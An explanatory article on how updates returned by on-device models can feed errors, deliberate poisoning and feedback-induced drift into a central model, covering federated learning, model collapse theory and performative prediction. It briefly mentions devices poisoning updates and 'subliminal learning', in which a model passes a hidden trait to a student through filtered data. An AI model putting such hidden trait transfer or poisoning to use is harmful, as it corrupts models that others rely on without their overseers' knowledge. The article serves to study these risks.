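# How updates from on-device models can amplify errors, poisoning and drift in a central model

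## What devices send back and why it is expected to help

Many phones, cars and household devices now run machine-learning models. A phone keyboard predicts the next word without contacting a server, and a shopping app can re-order its recommendations while the user scrolls. These device models are usually copies or smaller versions of a central model on a company's servers. Running them locally cuts delays and costs. The survey *Collaborative Learning of On-Device Small Model and Cloud-Based Large Model* (Niu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate by the phone maker Vivo that 300 million users making ten requests a day to a cloud model would cost about 30 million yuan daily. Local processing also keeps more of the user's data on the device.

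A company can collect what its devices have picked up in use, retrain the central model on it and send the improved version back to them. The best-known form is federated learning, in which devices train on their own data and send back only the changes to the model, which a server then combines. At the end of 2021, Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, put the "co-evolution" of large cloud models and small device models on its list of ten technology trends for the coming year. *Collaborative Inference and Learning between Edge SLMs and Cloud LLMs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the industry's interest to that list. The hope is that the cloud and device models will keep improving each other. But what the devices send back can also introduce mistakes and deliberate corruption into the central model, which then goes out to everybody.

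### One round of the loop

*ECLM* (Zhuang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a full cycle of updates between a server and devices whose surroundings change. The server first trains a large model and divides it into modules. For each device, it picks the modules that suit the device's task and memory and sends them down as a smaller model. The device runs this model on its sensor data, retrains it from time to time on fresh data, and returns the retrained modules. The server merges each one with the same module from other devices, then uses the merged central model to supply the device models for the next round.

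Many real systems skip a step. Some devices never train anything and only report what happened when they used the model. Some companies send models to devices and take almost nothing back. It is most useful to follow the return path, meaning everything devices send to the server that influences later training.

### Four kinds of return

Niu and colleagues name four things a device can send to the server: execution results, samples, features and parameter updates. The server can check some of these much better than others.

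An execution result is a report on how a task went. *LSRP* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design in which a cloud language model writes two alternative sets of guidelines for the same request. A small model on the phone follows both, using private data that never leaves the phone, then scores the outcomes and labels the guidelines "prefer" or "reject". The server fine-tunes the cloud model on those labels. It can see the request, the guidelines and the labels but not the private data, so it can't check whether a label is right. The small model that assigns the labels is also weaker than the cloud model they are used to correct.

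Samples are pieces of data, such as a recording or a sentence. People who dictate to Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, can choose to donate snippets of their speech, according to Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better*. The server then has a recording that a person could listen to, but not the correct transcript. For its speech models, Google uses annotations from human reviewers or from machines. Human annotations are of higher quality, while machine annotations are easier to produce in bulk. When a machine transcript is wrong, it enters training with nothing to distinguish it from a correct one.

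Features are the lists of numbers that a model computes from an image or a sound on the way to its answer. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, has used them to work out which product a livestream seller is showing. *Device-Unimodal Cloud-Multimodal Collaboration for Livestreaming Content Understanding* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2023) describes the system, in which the seller's phone handles most video frames alone and uploads features for the few that remain. The server doesn't receive the picture, so it can't check whether the features represent it properly. As each phone's model adapts to its own seller, its features also drift away from those the cloud model was built to handle, so the system needs a module to translate them.

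A parameter update is the change in a model's weights that a device computes from its own data. For years, phones running Gboard trained a model briefly on what their owners had typed and sent the resulting weight changes to a server. The server receives the size and direction of each change, but not the typed text. With secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique, it can read only the sum of the updates from many phones.

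### Averaging updates from unlike devices

To turn thousands of parameter updates into one model the server needs a rule. The default is federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

Here wₜ is the central model's list of weights at the start of round t, and wₜ₊₁ is the list the server sends out next. Σₖ means the sum over all devices k taking part in the round. Device k starts from wₜ, trains on its own nₖ examples and returns Δₖ, the difference between its final weights and wₜ. The total number of examples across those devices is n, so the fractions nₖ / n add up to one, and a device with twice as many examples as another counts twice as much.

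Suppose three phones hold 100, 300 and 600 examples, and for one weight they return changes of +0.4, +0.2 and −0.1. The server multiplies each change by that phone's share of the examples, regardless of whether the change is correct, and adds the results. The weight therefore moves by 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.1, which is +0.04. It goes up even though the phone with 60% of the examples returned a decrease, because the size of each change counts as well as the amount of data behind it.

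The three phones in that example may disagree without any attack, simply because their data is uneven, meaning that its distribution differs from device to device. Such data is called non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". Zhuang and colleagues give the example of object recognition, where the central model has to recognise every object that any device might encounter, but each device encounters only the small subset around it. Devices that train on different subsets can push the same weights in conflicting directions, and plain averaging may then produce a model that is worse for everyone. They propose averaging module by module instead. Li and colleagues add that tuning on one device can overfit to its few examples, while central updates risk diluting patterns that only some devices see.

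### What returns in three deployed systems

Taobao's livestream recogniser sends the features of difficult frames to the cloud, while the phone uses the seller's manual labels to retrain its local model. Zhu and colleagues describe the uploaded features as an aid to recognition, so they feed back into the central model only if Taobao also trains it on them. In 2025, Niu and colleagues listed the system among large-scale production uses. In August 2026, the company's livestream team published *TLive-Omni*, a model that takes in speech, video frames, product images and on-screen text together. It is unclear whether the older phone-side recogniser still runs.

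Taobao's recommendations show the loop more clearly. In *EdgeRec* (2020), the server sends the phone 100 candidate items, the phone re-ranks the ones its owner has not yet seen, and logs of what happened go back to the cloud, which builds training samples from them. In a newer system, a small language model on the phone guesses what the shopper will search for next. The phone sends that guess to the cloud as a query and receives matching items. *RecGPT-Mobile* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a month-long test of this system on tens of millions of users, clicks rose by 1.8% and payments by 2.7% on average. Of the model's training samples, 60% came from purchase and search logs, 15% came from a language model's rewriting, and 5% were annotated by people.

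Gboard has moved from sending parameter updates to sending encrypted samples. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, July 2025) reported that every Gboard language model in production that trains on user data does so through federated learning with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise so that the finished model reveals very little about any one participant. Google's undated help page fits that older system, telling users that federated learning does not send what they type, only "what it learns". *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) described its replacement, already in production, in which phones upload the training data itself in encrypted form. Only programs that Google has published in advance can decrypt the data, inside secure server hardware that shields it from Google's own staff.

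The change widened the pool of contributors. When Google trained a Japanese model the old way, 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed over 38 days. Phones that were available more often, or at unpopular hours, were more likely to be included, which is itself a source of uneven data. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Daly and colleagues also compared an English model trained the new way with the production model, with 3.5 million devices in each arm of the test. Typing speed and the rate at which people changed Gboard's suggestions stayed level. The gains were stronger privacy (a privacy budget about a third the size) and faster training (three weeks instead of two months).

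So far the new system has trained models of up to 10 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. Phones influence larger models indirectly. Xu and Zhang describe how small models trained on users' typing help score synthetic text, so that examples resembling real typing get more weight when Google fine-tunes the larger model behind Gboard's proofreading.

Apple's devices send back little for training its models. Apple Intelligence uses a model of roughly 3 billion parameters on the device and a larger one on Apple's servers, and Apple states that it does not train either on users' private data or interactions. Instead, Apple generates synthetic data, and the devices of users who opt in to device analytics compare it locally with real user data, as MacRumors' *Here's How Apple Is Working to Improve Apple Intelligence* explains. Apple receives a statistical signal about overall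 trends, which can guide later training without exposing what any one person wrote. MacStories reported that in 2025 this covered only Genmoji, the custom emoji generator, with writing tools and other features to follow.

Research designs go further than any of these products. In *ML-ECS* (2026), devices tune their models on several types of private data. The server then aggregates the results and uses them to update its own, larger model.

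### The case for a virtuous cycle

Niu and colleagues call this loop a "virtuous cycle": the central model improves the device models, whose returns improve the central model in turn. They don't lay the argument out step by step. Reconstructed, it needs four premises:

1. What devices return contains information that the central model lacks.
2. Deploying the model does not distort the data that devices return later.
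3. Dishonest devices are too few to matter.
4. The server can tell a bad contribution from a good one that is merely unusual.

There is decent evidence that what devices send back can carry new information. Zhuang and colleagues simulated changing surroundings by replacing a fifth of each device's images at every time step. A device model that never changed lost around 11% in accuracy. Retraining it on the device alone helped, but left it about 10% below a model extracted from a central model that had learned from the new data on all devices. For Gboard, Xu and Zhang also found training on real typing critical before launch, even though synthetic text written to resemble phone messages improved next-word accuracy by 22.8% relative to training on web text.

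However, that evidence concerns data from people and the world. A machine transcript or a small model's "prefer" label is partly a model's own output, and it may contain little new information. It may also contain honest errors, which are mistakes that nobody introduced deliberately. Repeated training on model output can compound these errors into model collapse, a growing loss of accuracy compared with training on natural data.

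The premise about distortion looks weakest for recommendations. A Taobao log records how shoppers responded to the items a model showed them, but not how they would have responded to the items it left out. Feedback-induced drift is the change that a deployed model causes in its training data, along with the resulting change in the model. This drift will happen even if every device in the loop is accurate and honest.

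Poisoning is the deliberate corruption of samples, results or parameter updates in order to change the central model. The survey's closing discussion of future directions covers privacy and uneven data but not poisoning, so it doesn't defend the premise that dishonest devices don't matter. That premise needs a defence because a phone's owner controls the phone. Intel's OpenFL, as Daly and colleagues note, also puts secure hardware on the participating machines so that the server can verify which code produced an update. This is only a partial remedy, because verified code can still run on false data.

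Uneven data makes it hard for the server to reliably spot attackers, so even a handful are a problem. The one phone that has seen a rare object, or whose owner types in a dialect, returns an update unlike all the others, and that update is the most valuable kind because it holds what the central model lacks. Privacy protection makes it even harder to tell such updates from attacks. Under Gboard's new system, engineers cannot read a suspicious upload, so Google has to write any check into the published program before the phones send anything.

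## Errors that return as training data

The first premise is that devices return information the central model lacks. This can fail even when every device is honest, because the central model may be learning from its own errors. How far those errors build up depends on how much correct data arrives with them and whether the devices' mistakes are biased in the same direction.

### How an error feeds back

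Suppose the central model has an error e, for example an overestimate of how often people want a certain word. Device models label a share a of the data for the next round. As copies of the central model they inherit e, and they add a bias b of their own, perhaps because shrinking a model to fit on a phone pushes its answers in one direction. The rest of the data is correct. If the retrained model takes on the average error of its training data, then:

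next error = a(e + b)

The error stops changing when e = a(e + b), which gives e = ab / (1 − a). The table starts from a central model with no error and gives the results as multiples of b.

| Share labelled by devices (a) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 20 rounds | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 99 |
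| 1 | 1 | 5 | 20 | never |

When devices label half the data, the central model's error levels off at b, the bias the devices add in a single round. When they label 90%, it levels off at nine times b. When they label all of it, leaving no correct data, the error grows by b every round without limit. The rows for 0.99 and 1 stay close for 20 rounds, so an engineer who watches only the early rounds can't tell whether the error will eventually level off, as it does at 0.99, or keep growing, as it does at 1.

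The same loop can also reduce errors. When a is 0.9, a central model's initial error of 20b falls to 18.9b in the first round and keeps falling toward 9b, whereas the error of a model that starts with none rises toward 9b. A company might therefore see a rough early model improve for months and wrongly expect a good model to improve too.

The analysis so far assumes that nobody corrects the central model's mistakes, but people sometimes do, as when a user fixes a transcript. If such corrections remove a share r of the inherited error, the next error is a((1 − r)e + b). With a at 0.9, removing a tenth of the inherited error each round lowers the settling point from 9b to about 4.7b. Even when a is 1, the error now stops growing at 10b. These corrections supply the new information that the first premise requires.

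The b in the formula is an average over all devices. If one phone's model guesses too high and another's too low, their biases cancel. Device models of the same design, compressed by the same software, are more likely to err in the same direction. When they do, adding more phones doesn't reduce the average bias. The inherited error e doesn't cancel either, because every device got it from the same source.

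### Model collapse

Most research on model collapse leaves out the bias b. The errors in these studies come only from chance. A finite sample never matches its source exactly, and the next model learns the sample's random deviations.

In the simplest case, the model is a bell curve fitted to n natural values. In each round, n new values drawn from the curve replace the old ones, and a new curve is fitted to them. Samples often miss the rare values at the edges, and later fits cannot recover them once the old data is gone. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who described model collapse in 2023, proved that under this procedure the curve's spread eventually shrinks to zero while its centre drifts away from the true value.

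Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, repeated the exercise but kept all the earlier data, so that each fit used the natural values and every synthetic value since. The collapse disappeared. On average, the variance of the curve settled at a fixed fraction of its original value:

sin(π/√n) / (π/√n)

That comes to 84% with ten values per round and 98% with a hundred. The natural values' share of the total shrinks toward zero, but they still keep the curve stable.

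Kazdan and colleagues found the same contrast in language models. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on an instruction-following dataset and then on the models' own answers, with about 12,500 new examples per round. The models got steadily worse at predicting natural text when each round's data replaced the earlier data, but not when the data accumulated. A company that can't afford to train on a growing dataset could instead train on a random subset of fixed size. The error then rose further than with full accumulation, but it usually levelled off.

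Keeping old data prevents collapse, but it isn't enough to make a model better. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) proves that if new data contains no new information about the world, some method could learn at least as well from the original data as any model does from the new data. This holds for a broad class of loss functions, even when the new data is added to the old. Synthetic data can still help in practice. Kazdan and colleagues found cases where accumulating it lowered the error on natural data, because the synthetic points filled gaps that a crude method had left between the natural ones. A better method could have filled those gaps without synthetic data.

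Fresh natural data changes the picture. Bakshi and Chakraborty analyse a simplified language model that estimates how likely each next word is. Let R₀ be its expected squared error after training on n natural examples. In each later round it trains on n new examples, of which an expected share a comes from its own previous version. Its error then follows:

Rₜ = R₀ + ((n − 1)/n) · a² · Rₜ₋₁

The first term is the new sampling error from each round, and the second is the remaining old error. For large n, the total error settles near R₀ / (1 − a²), which is 1.3 times R₀ when half the data is synthetic and 5.3 times when 90% is. With purely synthetic data it settles at nR₀, the error of a model trained on a single example. Unlike the error in the illustration, it can't grow forever, because the error in a probability is bounded.

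Unlike in the illustration, the error in this model shrinks to zero if each round brings more data than the last and the natural share stays above some fixed level. More data averages out sampling error because it is noise, but does not reduce a bias b. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, similarly find that a constant proportion of natural data is enough for the process to converge when transformers, the architecture behind most language models, learn from examples in their input.

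### Why mixing in natural data may not be a cure

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, come to a much gloomier conclusion. They find that even 1% synthetic data can cause collapse, and that mixing it with natural data doesn't generally help. They study a model that fits a straight-line relationship to n examples with d input variables. A share a of the examples have synthetic labels, which follow a slightly wrong rule. When n is much larger than d, the error on natural data is roughly:

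σ²d/n + a²c²

Here σ² is the random noise in the labels and c² measures how far the wrong rule is from the true one. More data shrinks the first term but does not change the second, so the error eventually reaches a floor. The same floor appears in the illustration, where a central model that starts with no error has an error of ab after one round, and so a squared error of a²b².

Researchers define collapse differently, and a model can easily meet one definition and not another. Dohmatob and colleagues say a model has collapsed when extra training data stops improving it, even if it works well. At 1% synthetic data, the error floor is only a ten-thousandth of c². Kazdan and colleagues reserve the word for models that deteriorate until they are useless.

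The results also rest on different assumptions about the synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues let each round's model label part of the data for the next, and added plenty of fresh natural data every time. The original mismatch faded and more data helped again, because the wrong rule entered only once. This amounts to setting b to zero after the first round. If device models add the same bias every round, this recovery does not happen. Even when the mismatch faded, training on the natural data alone gave better results in their experiment.

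The hopeful results apply best when the returned data is natural, such as typed text, or when device errors are random. When a compressed device model produces the labels, a lasting mismatch seems the more realistic assumption.

The effect of synthetic data also depends on how much natural data is available. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Gemma 2 model on many mixtures of the two. Adding around a thousand synthetic examples reduced the error when there were 1,024 natural examples or fewer, but above that number, synthetic data almost always made the model worse. A central model might therefore improve with machine-labelled speech in a dialect for which it has only a few hundred recordings, but get worse with the same kind of data in standard English, for which it has many more.

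A server could try to filter out the synthetic data. If a pool is 10% natural, and a classifier keeps 90% of the natural examples and 20% of the synthetic ones, the natural share rises to a third, by the formula Bakshi and Chakraborty give for such filters. That would cut the settling point in the illustration from 9b to 2b. The filter gets harder to build as the device models improve, because their output looks more like natural data.

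Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, suggest capping the synthetic share at 10% for medical, legal or financial reasoning, 30 to 50% for models that follow instructions, and 60 to 90% for low-risk creative work. They offer no experiment to support these exact numbers. In the illustration, a 10% share gives a settled error of about a ninth of b and a 90% share gives 9b, so the choice of limit matters a great deal when the devices share a bias.

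### Models that learn from one another

A server with a million devices is a network of models, not a single model training on its own output. Some devices download every update, while others miss them for years. Some learn from people and others mostly from machine output. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) gives a theorem for networks like this.

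A graph can represent how models train on each other's output. Each point is a model or a source of natural data, and an arrow from A to B means that B trains on data from A. A point with no incoming arrows is a stable source, which is either natural data or a frozen model that produces output but never retrains. Every other point is a learning model. In each round, all learning models retrain on new samples from the points whose arrows lead to them.

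To define collapse, Wu and colleagues divide a model's expected error by the error it would have had with the same training method and the same number of natural examples. The model collapses if this ratio has no upper bound as the rounds go on.

Whether a learning model collapses depends only on the arrows. A learning model is cut off if no chain of arrows leads to it from any stable source. A learning model collapses if it is cut off or if a chain of arrows leads to it from a model that is cut off, and otherwise it doesn't collapse.

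Plenty of natural data may not prevent a model from collapsing. In one of the paper's examples, three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on natural data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if natural data makes up 99% of the fourth model's training data.

The simplest closed group is a single model that trains only on its own output. Every round adds new sampling error that nothing corrects, so after t rounds the model's squared error is about t times that of a single fit. Suppose a central model draws 10% of its data from this source and 90% from real-world data, with the same total number of examples. It picks up a tenth of the source's error, or a hundredth of its squared error. This doubles the central model's squared error after 100 rounds and multiplies it by 11 after 1,000. The growth never stops, but it can be very slow: if a company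 retrains monthly, the squared error takes more than eight years to double. With half the data from the closed source, it doubles in only four rounds.

The theorem is mostly reassuring when applied to a fleet of devices. If the server adds natural data every round and all devices download the resulting model, a chain of arrows runs from nature through the central model to every device, so no model collapses. Sending out updates therefore protects the server as well as the users.

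Devices that keep uploading but stop downloading are the dangerous ones. A group of cars might adapt to one another's labels for years while still sending samples to the server. If no natural data reaches them, they are a closed group, and their errors enter the central model and spread from there to every other device. An old phone that never retrains can't cause collapse in this sense, however poor its labels are, because its frozen model counts as a stable source.

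A small change to the arrows can also make a safe arrangement unsafe. In another of the paper's examples, a frozen model teaches four others, one of which also learns from natural data. Adding one arrow makes the teacher start training on the output of a student that learns only from the teacher. These two models now learn only from each other, and all five models collapse. A company would make the same change if it replaced a fixed central model with one that learns only from the devices it has taught.

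Wu and colleagues simulated both arrangements for 50 rounds with three simple kinds of statistical model. When the teacher was frozen, every error ratio stayed below 5. When the teacher was updated, the ratios rose at a roughly constant rate, and the largest passed 80. The theorem doesn't cover image generators, but those trained on handwritten digits and small photographs showed the same difference between the two arrangements.

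The theorem has limits that matter for real devices. It assumes that all the models have the same target, but the right answers differ between two phones whose owners speak different dialects. It assumes that the noise averages out to zero, which excludes a shared bias, so a network that can't collapse by this definition might still settle at an error of 9b. The guarantee for linear models also requires them to do about equally well on natural data, which is doubtful for a phone with a few hundred examples and a server with billions. Finally, the theorem assumes that there are no attackers and that the models exchange samples, not parameter updates.

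### Sending back only the hard cases

Devices rarely return all their data. A common way to save bandwidth is to upload only the cases the device model is unsure about, as Taobao's livestream recogniser does with difficult video frames. The server then processes the cases where the device needs help, but it never receives the ones the device model gets wrong with high confidence.

Suppose a phone's model handles 1,000 cases. It labels 900 with high confidence and gets 45 wrong, and labels the other 100 with low confidence and gets 40 wrong. The phone uploads the 100 low-confidence cases, people label them correctly, and the retrained model gets them all right. Total mistakes fall from 85 to 45, but the remaining 45 are all high-confidence mistakes, which the phone will never send to people for labeling. If the phone's high-confidence answers also enter the training data as labels, the central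 model is trained to repeat those 45 mistakes.

The obvious remedy is to upload a random sample of the confident cases. A 2% sample would be 18 cases per phone and would contain about one mistake. That is too few to be much use for one phone, but the samples from 10,000 phones would contain about 9,000 confident mistakes. Someone would still have to find the right answers, and another copy of the same model can't be relied on for this because it is likely to be confidently wrong on the same cases.

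The opposite filter, which keeps only typical cases, can be worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations such as hospitals that generate synthetic data and keep the samples that most resemble their own records. Such filtering is a standard recommendation against model collapse, but each hospital sees only part of the patient population, so its filter discards realistic cases that are rare there.

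Qiao and colleagues add such a filter to the bell-curve exercise. Each round draws new values, keeps those closest to a local target and adds them to all the earlier data. Accumulating data keeps the spread stable without the filter, but they prove that with it the centre moves to the local target and the spread shrinks to zero. In their simulations, diversity falls quickly at first, then slowly over a long period. Natural data enters only at the start in this set-up, so a steady supply might prevent the full collapse. A phone that returns synthetic samples only when they look like its owner's past data would apply the same kind of filter. As a partial remedy, Qiao and colleagues build a shared reference from several organisations without pooling their records, and report that it reduces the loss of diversity.

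### Large models that learn from small ones

The central model is usually much larger than the device models whose labels it learns from. The illustration assumed it copies all their mistakes, but a capable model may detect that some labels are wrong.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a model at roughly the level of the much older GPT-2. On language tasks, the fine-tuned model performed close to the level of GPT-3.5, far better than the model that supplied its labels. Performance improved when the training included a term that let the large model keep its own confident answers when they conflicted with the labels. The gains were much smaller when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. This is a concern because some on-device designs return similar "prefer" and "reject" labels.

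A large model can correct a wrong label only if its own answer is right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that the gains from training a strong model on a weaker model's labels depend heavily on the two models having learned different things. Device models that are copies or compressed versions of the central model share many of its blind spots, so their labels will probably help it less. Where both models are wrong, a training method that favours the central model's confident answers makes the mistake harder to remove.

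A larger model doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Dohmatob and colleagues had a language model with 124 million parameters write children's stories, then trained models of 124, 166 and 204 million parameters only on its output. With up to about 10 billion words and word fragments of training text, the larger models did better on the original kind of story. Beyond about 30 billion, they did worse than the smallest one. Their theory predicts this pattern because extra capacity helps while data is scarce, but with enough flawed data a larger model fits the flaws more closely. The models tested are tiny and similar in size, so the results are weak evidence about a central model a thousand times larger than the models on its devices.

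Models with a common origin can also pass on traits that are not visible in the data. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning" in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A second copy of the same base model, trained on that data, also came to prefer owls, even when the researchers had filtered the data. The effect disappeared when the two models had different bases. A device model fine-tuned from the central model has the common base that this effect requires, but a smaller model built separately may not.

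### Federated learning

Nearly all of this evidence concerns models that exchange samples or labels. In federated learning, the server receives parameter updates instead, and Xie and Hu call model collapse in that setting "largely unexplored". They ask how collapse would appear after a server averages the updates, and whether uneven data would make it spread faster.

If a phone trains on words its owner typed, its update reflects natural data, and the hopeful results are the better guide. If the phone's own model labels the data, the outcome depends on the form of the labels. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%. Training on that exact probability changes nothing, because the model already outputs it. Training on a flat "yes" pushes the probability above 70%, whether or not "yes" is correct. Phones that start from the same central model and train on flat labels will tend to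 push the same doubtful answers in the same direction, and averaging their updates preserves the shared push.

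## Drift caused by the model's own influence

Natural data keeps a model's errors from accumulating only if the model doesn't influence that data, and the second premise assumes that it doesn't. But when a keyboard suggests a phrase, some people will type it because it was suggested, and the phrase then appears in the data that the central model learns from next. That data is still natural and correctly recorded, since people did type the phrase, but it is no longer independent of the model.

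### Three things called drift

Engineers use the word "drift" for three different problems.

The world can change independently of the model, as when a new slang word spreads or a car maker launches a new vehicle. Retraining on fresh data is the right response to such changes.

Client drift occurs when devices train on different data. Devices usually take many training steps before they return an update, and each step moves a device's copy of the model toward the best setting for its own data. Suppose the best value of a weight is 0 for phone A and 10 for phone B, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value on phone A and nine times the squared distance on phone B. The total loss is lowest at 9, but if each phone trains until it reaches its own best value, plain averaging gives 5. Averaging after every small step would remove this bias, but the phones would have to communicate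 far more often.

Feedback-induced drift, which the model causes by changing what people do, is easy to mistake for a change in the world. *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts* (Li, Fenoglio and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each device summarises its data in a profile. The server uses the profiles to decide which updates to combine and which model suits each device. This helps with uneven data and change over time, but if a phrase became popular among users of a predictive keyboard, the profiles would look the same whether the cause was a hit song or the keyboard's own suggestions. If the keyboard was the cause, retraining on fresh data reinforces the drift.

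Users can also react to a model by leaving. *Performative Federated Learning* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of people with certain accents who give up on a speech recogniser because it misunderstands them too often. Their speech then disappears from the training data for the next version. Suppose the model gets 5% of words wrong for 900 users with a standard accent and 30% wrong for 100 users with a regional one. If everyone speaks equally often, the average error is 7.5%. If 80 of the regional speakers leave, the average falls to about 5.5%, although the model works no better for anyone.

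Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study this gap between the people in the data and everyone the model might serve. In their worst case, existing users behave as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite, so the data makes the model look more accurate than it is. They find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, but retraining on the distorted data can sometimes improve the guarantees for new users.

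### How retraining follows its own influence

Most of the theory builds on *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which defines a prediction as performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data comes from a fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a map, D(θ), which gives the distribution that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced:

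θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this drift as a repeating cycle in which the company optimises the model, deployment shifts the data, and the model no longer fits the data.

Suppose θ is a central model's estimate of how often people use a certain phrase per 100 messages. The higher the estimate, the more often phones suggest the phrase. When the estimate is 0, phones never suggest it and people use it once per 100 messages. Each extra point on the estimate adds 0.8 uses:

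average use = 1 + 0.8θ

The server retrains by setting θ to the average it observes. Starting from 0, the estimate rises to 1, 1.8, 2.44 and 2.95 in the first four rounds, and reaches 4.94 after 20. It settles at 5, because an estimate of 5 produces an average use of 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.

At that point, tests on current data show no error because people use the phrase five times, as the model predicts. The gap between predicted and actual use started at 1 and shrank by a fifth every round, so engineers who track it see steady improvement while the keyboard raises use of the phrase fivefold. The current data doesn't show that people would use the phrase only once without the suggestions.

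Keeping all the old data, which prevents model collapse, only slows this drift. If the server trains on the data from every round so far, the estimate is about 2.65 after 20 rounds and 3.3 after 100, but it still approaches 5. This is because every new batch is influenced by the model, and the new batches eventually outnumber the old ones.

### When retraining settles down

The 0.8 in the example is the map's sensitivity, ε. In general, sensitivity limits how far the data can move for each unit of change in the weights. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance by which data points must shift to turn one distribution into the other. They prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if:

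ε < γ / β

Here γ is the loss function's strong convexity, or how sharply the loss curves upward away from the best weights. β is its smoothness, which limits how quickly the loss's slope changes when the weights or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the keyboard example, with half the squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 1, so retraining converges if the sensitivity ε is below 1.

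Below that threshold, the estimate settles at 1 / (1 − ε), so the drift depends heavily on the sensitivity, ε. The estimate settles at about 1.1 for a sensitivity of 0.1, 2 for 0.5 and 20 for 0.95. With a sensitivity of 1.1, the estimate passes 57 after 20 rounds and keeps growing until something outside the formula stops it.

A model's influence can also make its own predictions wrong. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives the example of a traffic service that predicts a clear road and so sends drivers onto it. In an extreme case from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so repeated retraining switches the prediction between 1 and 0 indefinitely.

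Releasing updates less often doesn't avoid the drift. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing a model after every update with collecting more data between releases. Under the same conditions, both schedules converge to the same stable point, though saving up updates takes fewer releases and more data.

A real system may settle even when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Perdomo and colleagues used 18,357 real credit records to simulate loan applicants who could adjust three of their ten features to look more creditworthy. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the sensitivity was low and diverged when it was high. A version that took a single training step per round also settled at low sensitivities, although none of the settings met its theoretical condition for settling. But Perdomo and colleagues also show that without strong convexity, retraining can fail to settle however small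 the sensitivity is, and the loss of a neural network is generally not strongly convex.

### Why a stable model may not be the best one

A stable model is the best fit to the data it causes. The best model has the lowest loss after people have reacted to it. The two are the same in the keyboard example, but Perdomo and colleagues use a biased-coin example to show how they can differ.

Their coin could stand for a group of users who may or may not click on a video. Without any influence from the model, 60% would click. The model predicts a click rate of 0.5 + θ, and the actual rate is 0.6 + 0.3θ.

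| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 60% | 0.250 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Best | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The best model here is the one with the lowest prediction error, even though it exaggerates the click rate. Its exaggeration gets more people to click, and a group is easier to predict when more of its members do the same thing. The lower error doesn't mean that users are better off.

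Ordinary retraining would move from the best model back to the stable one, because the data would show that the best model predicts too many clicks. The data confirms the stable model's predictions, which is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. A company can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. Checking whether it is the best is harder, because current data generally doesn't show how people would react to a model the company hasn't released.

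When the model's influence is weak, the stable and best points are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that they are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how strongly the loss responds to a change in the data.

### Fleets of devices

Some users react to suggestions much more strongly than others. Jin and colleagues extend the theory to federated learning by giving every device its own data map and sensitivity. They prove that the fleet has a single stable point if the average sensitivity, weighted by each device's share of the data, is below γ/β, even if some devices are well above it.

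Suppose 90% of phones in the keyboard example have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other 10% have a sensitivity of 3. The estimate would never settle if the fleet contained only the second group, but it does settle in the mixed fleet because the average sensitivity is 0.75. It ends at 4 uses of the phrase per 100 messages, with the more sensitive group at 13 and everyone else at 3. Without the more sensitive group, it would have ended at 2, so a small group can double the central estimate behind everyone's suggestions.

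Jin and colleagues also prove that a version of federated averaging reaches the stable point, even if only some devices take part in each round. The proof requires the fleet's average loss to be strongly convex, the noise in the updates to be limited, and the training steps to shrink over time. In their simulation of 25 devices, the data has a mean of 10 without the model's influence, and the average sensitivity is 0.9. The central model settles at 100. Jin and colleagues treat convergence as a success, but if nobody wants the influence, the same proof shows that federated averaging carries the drift all the way to the stable point.

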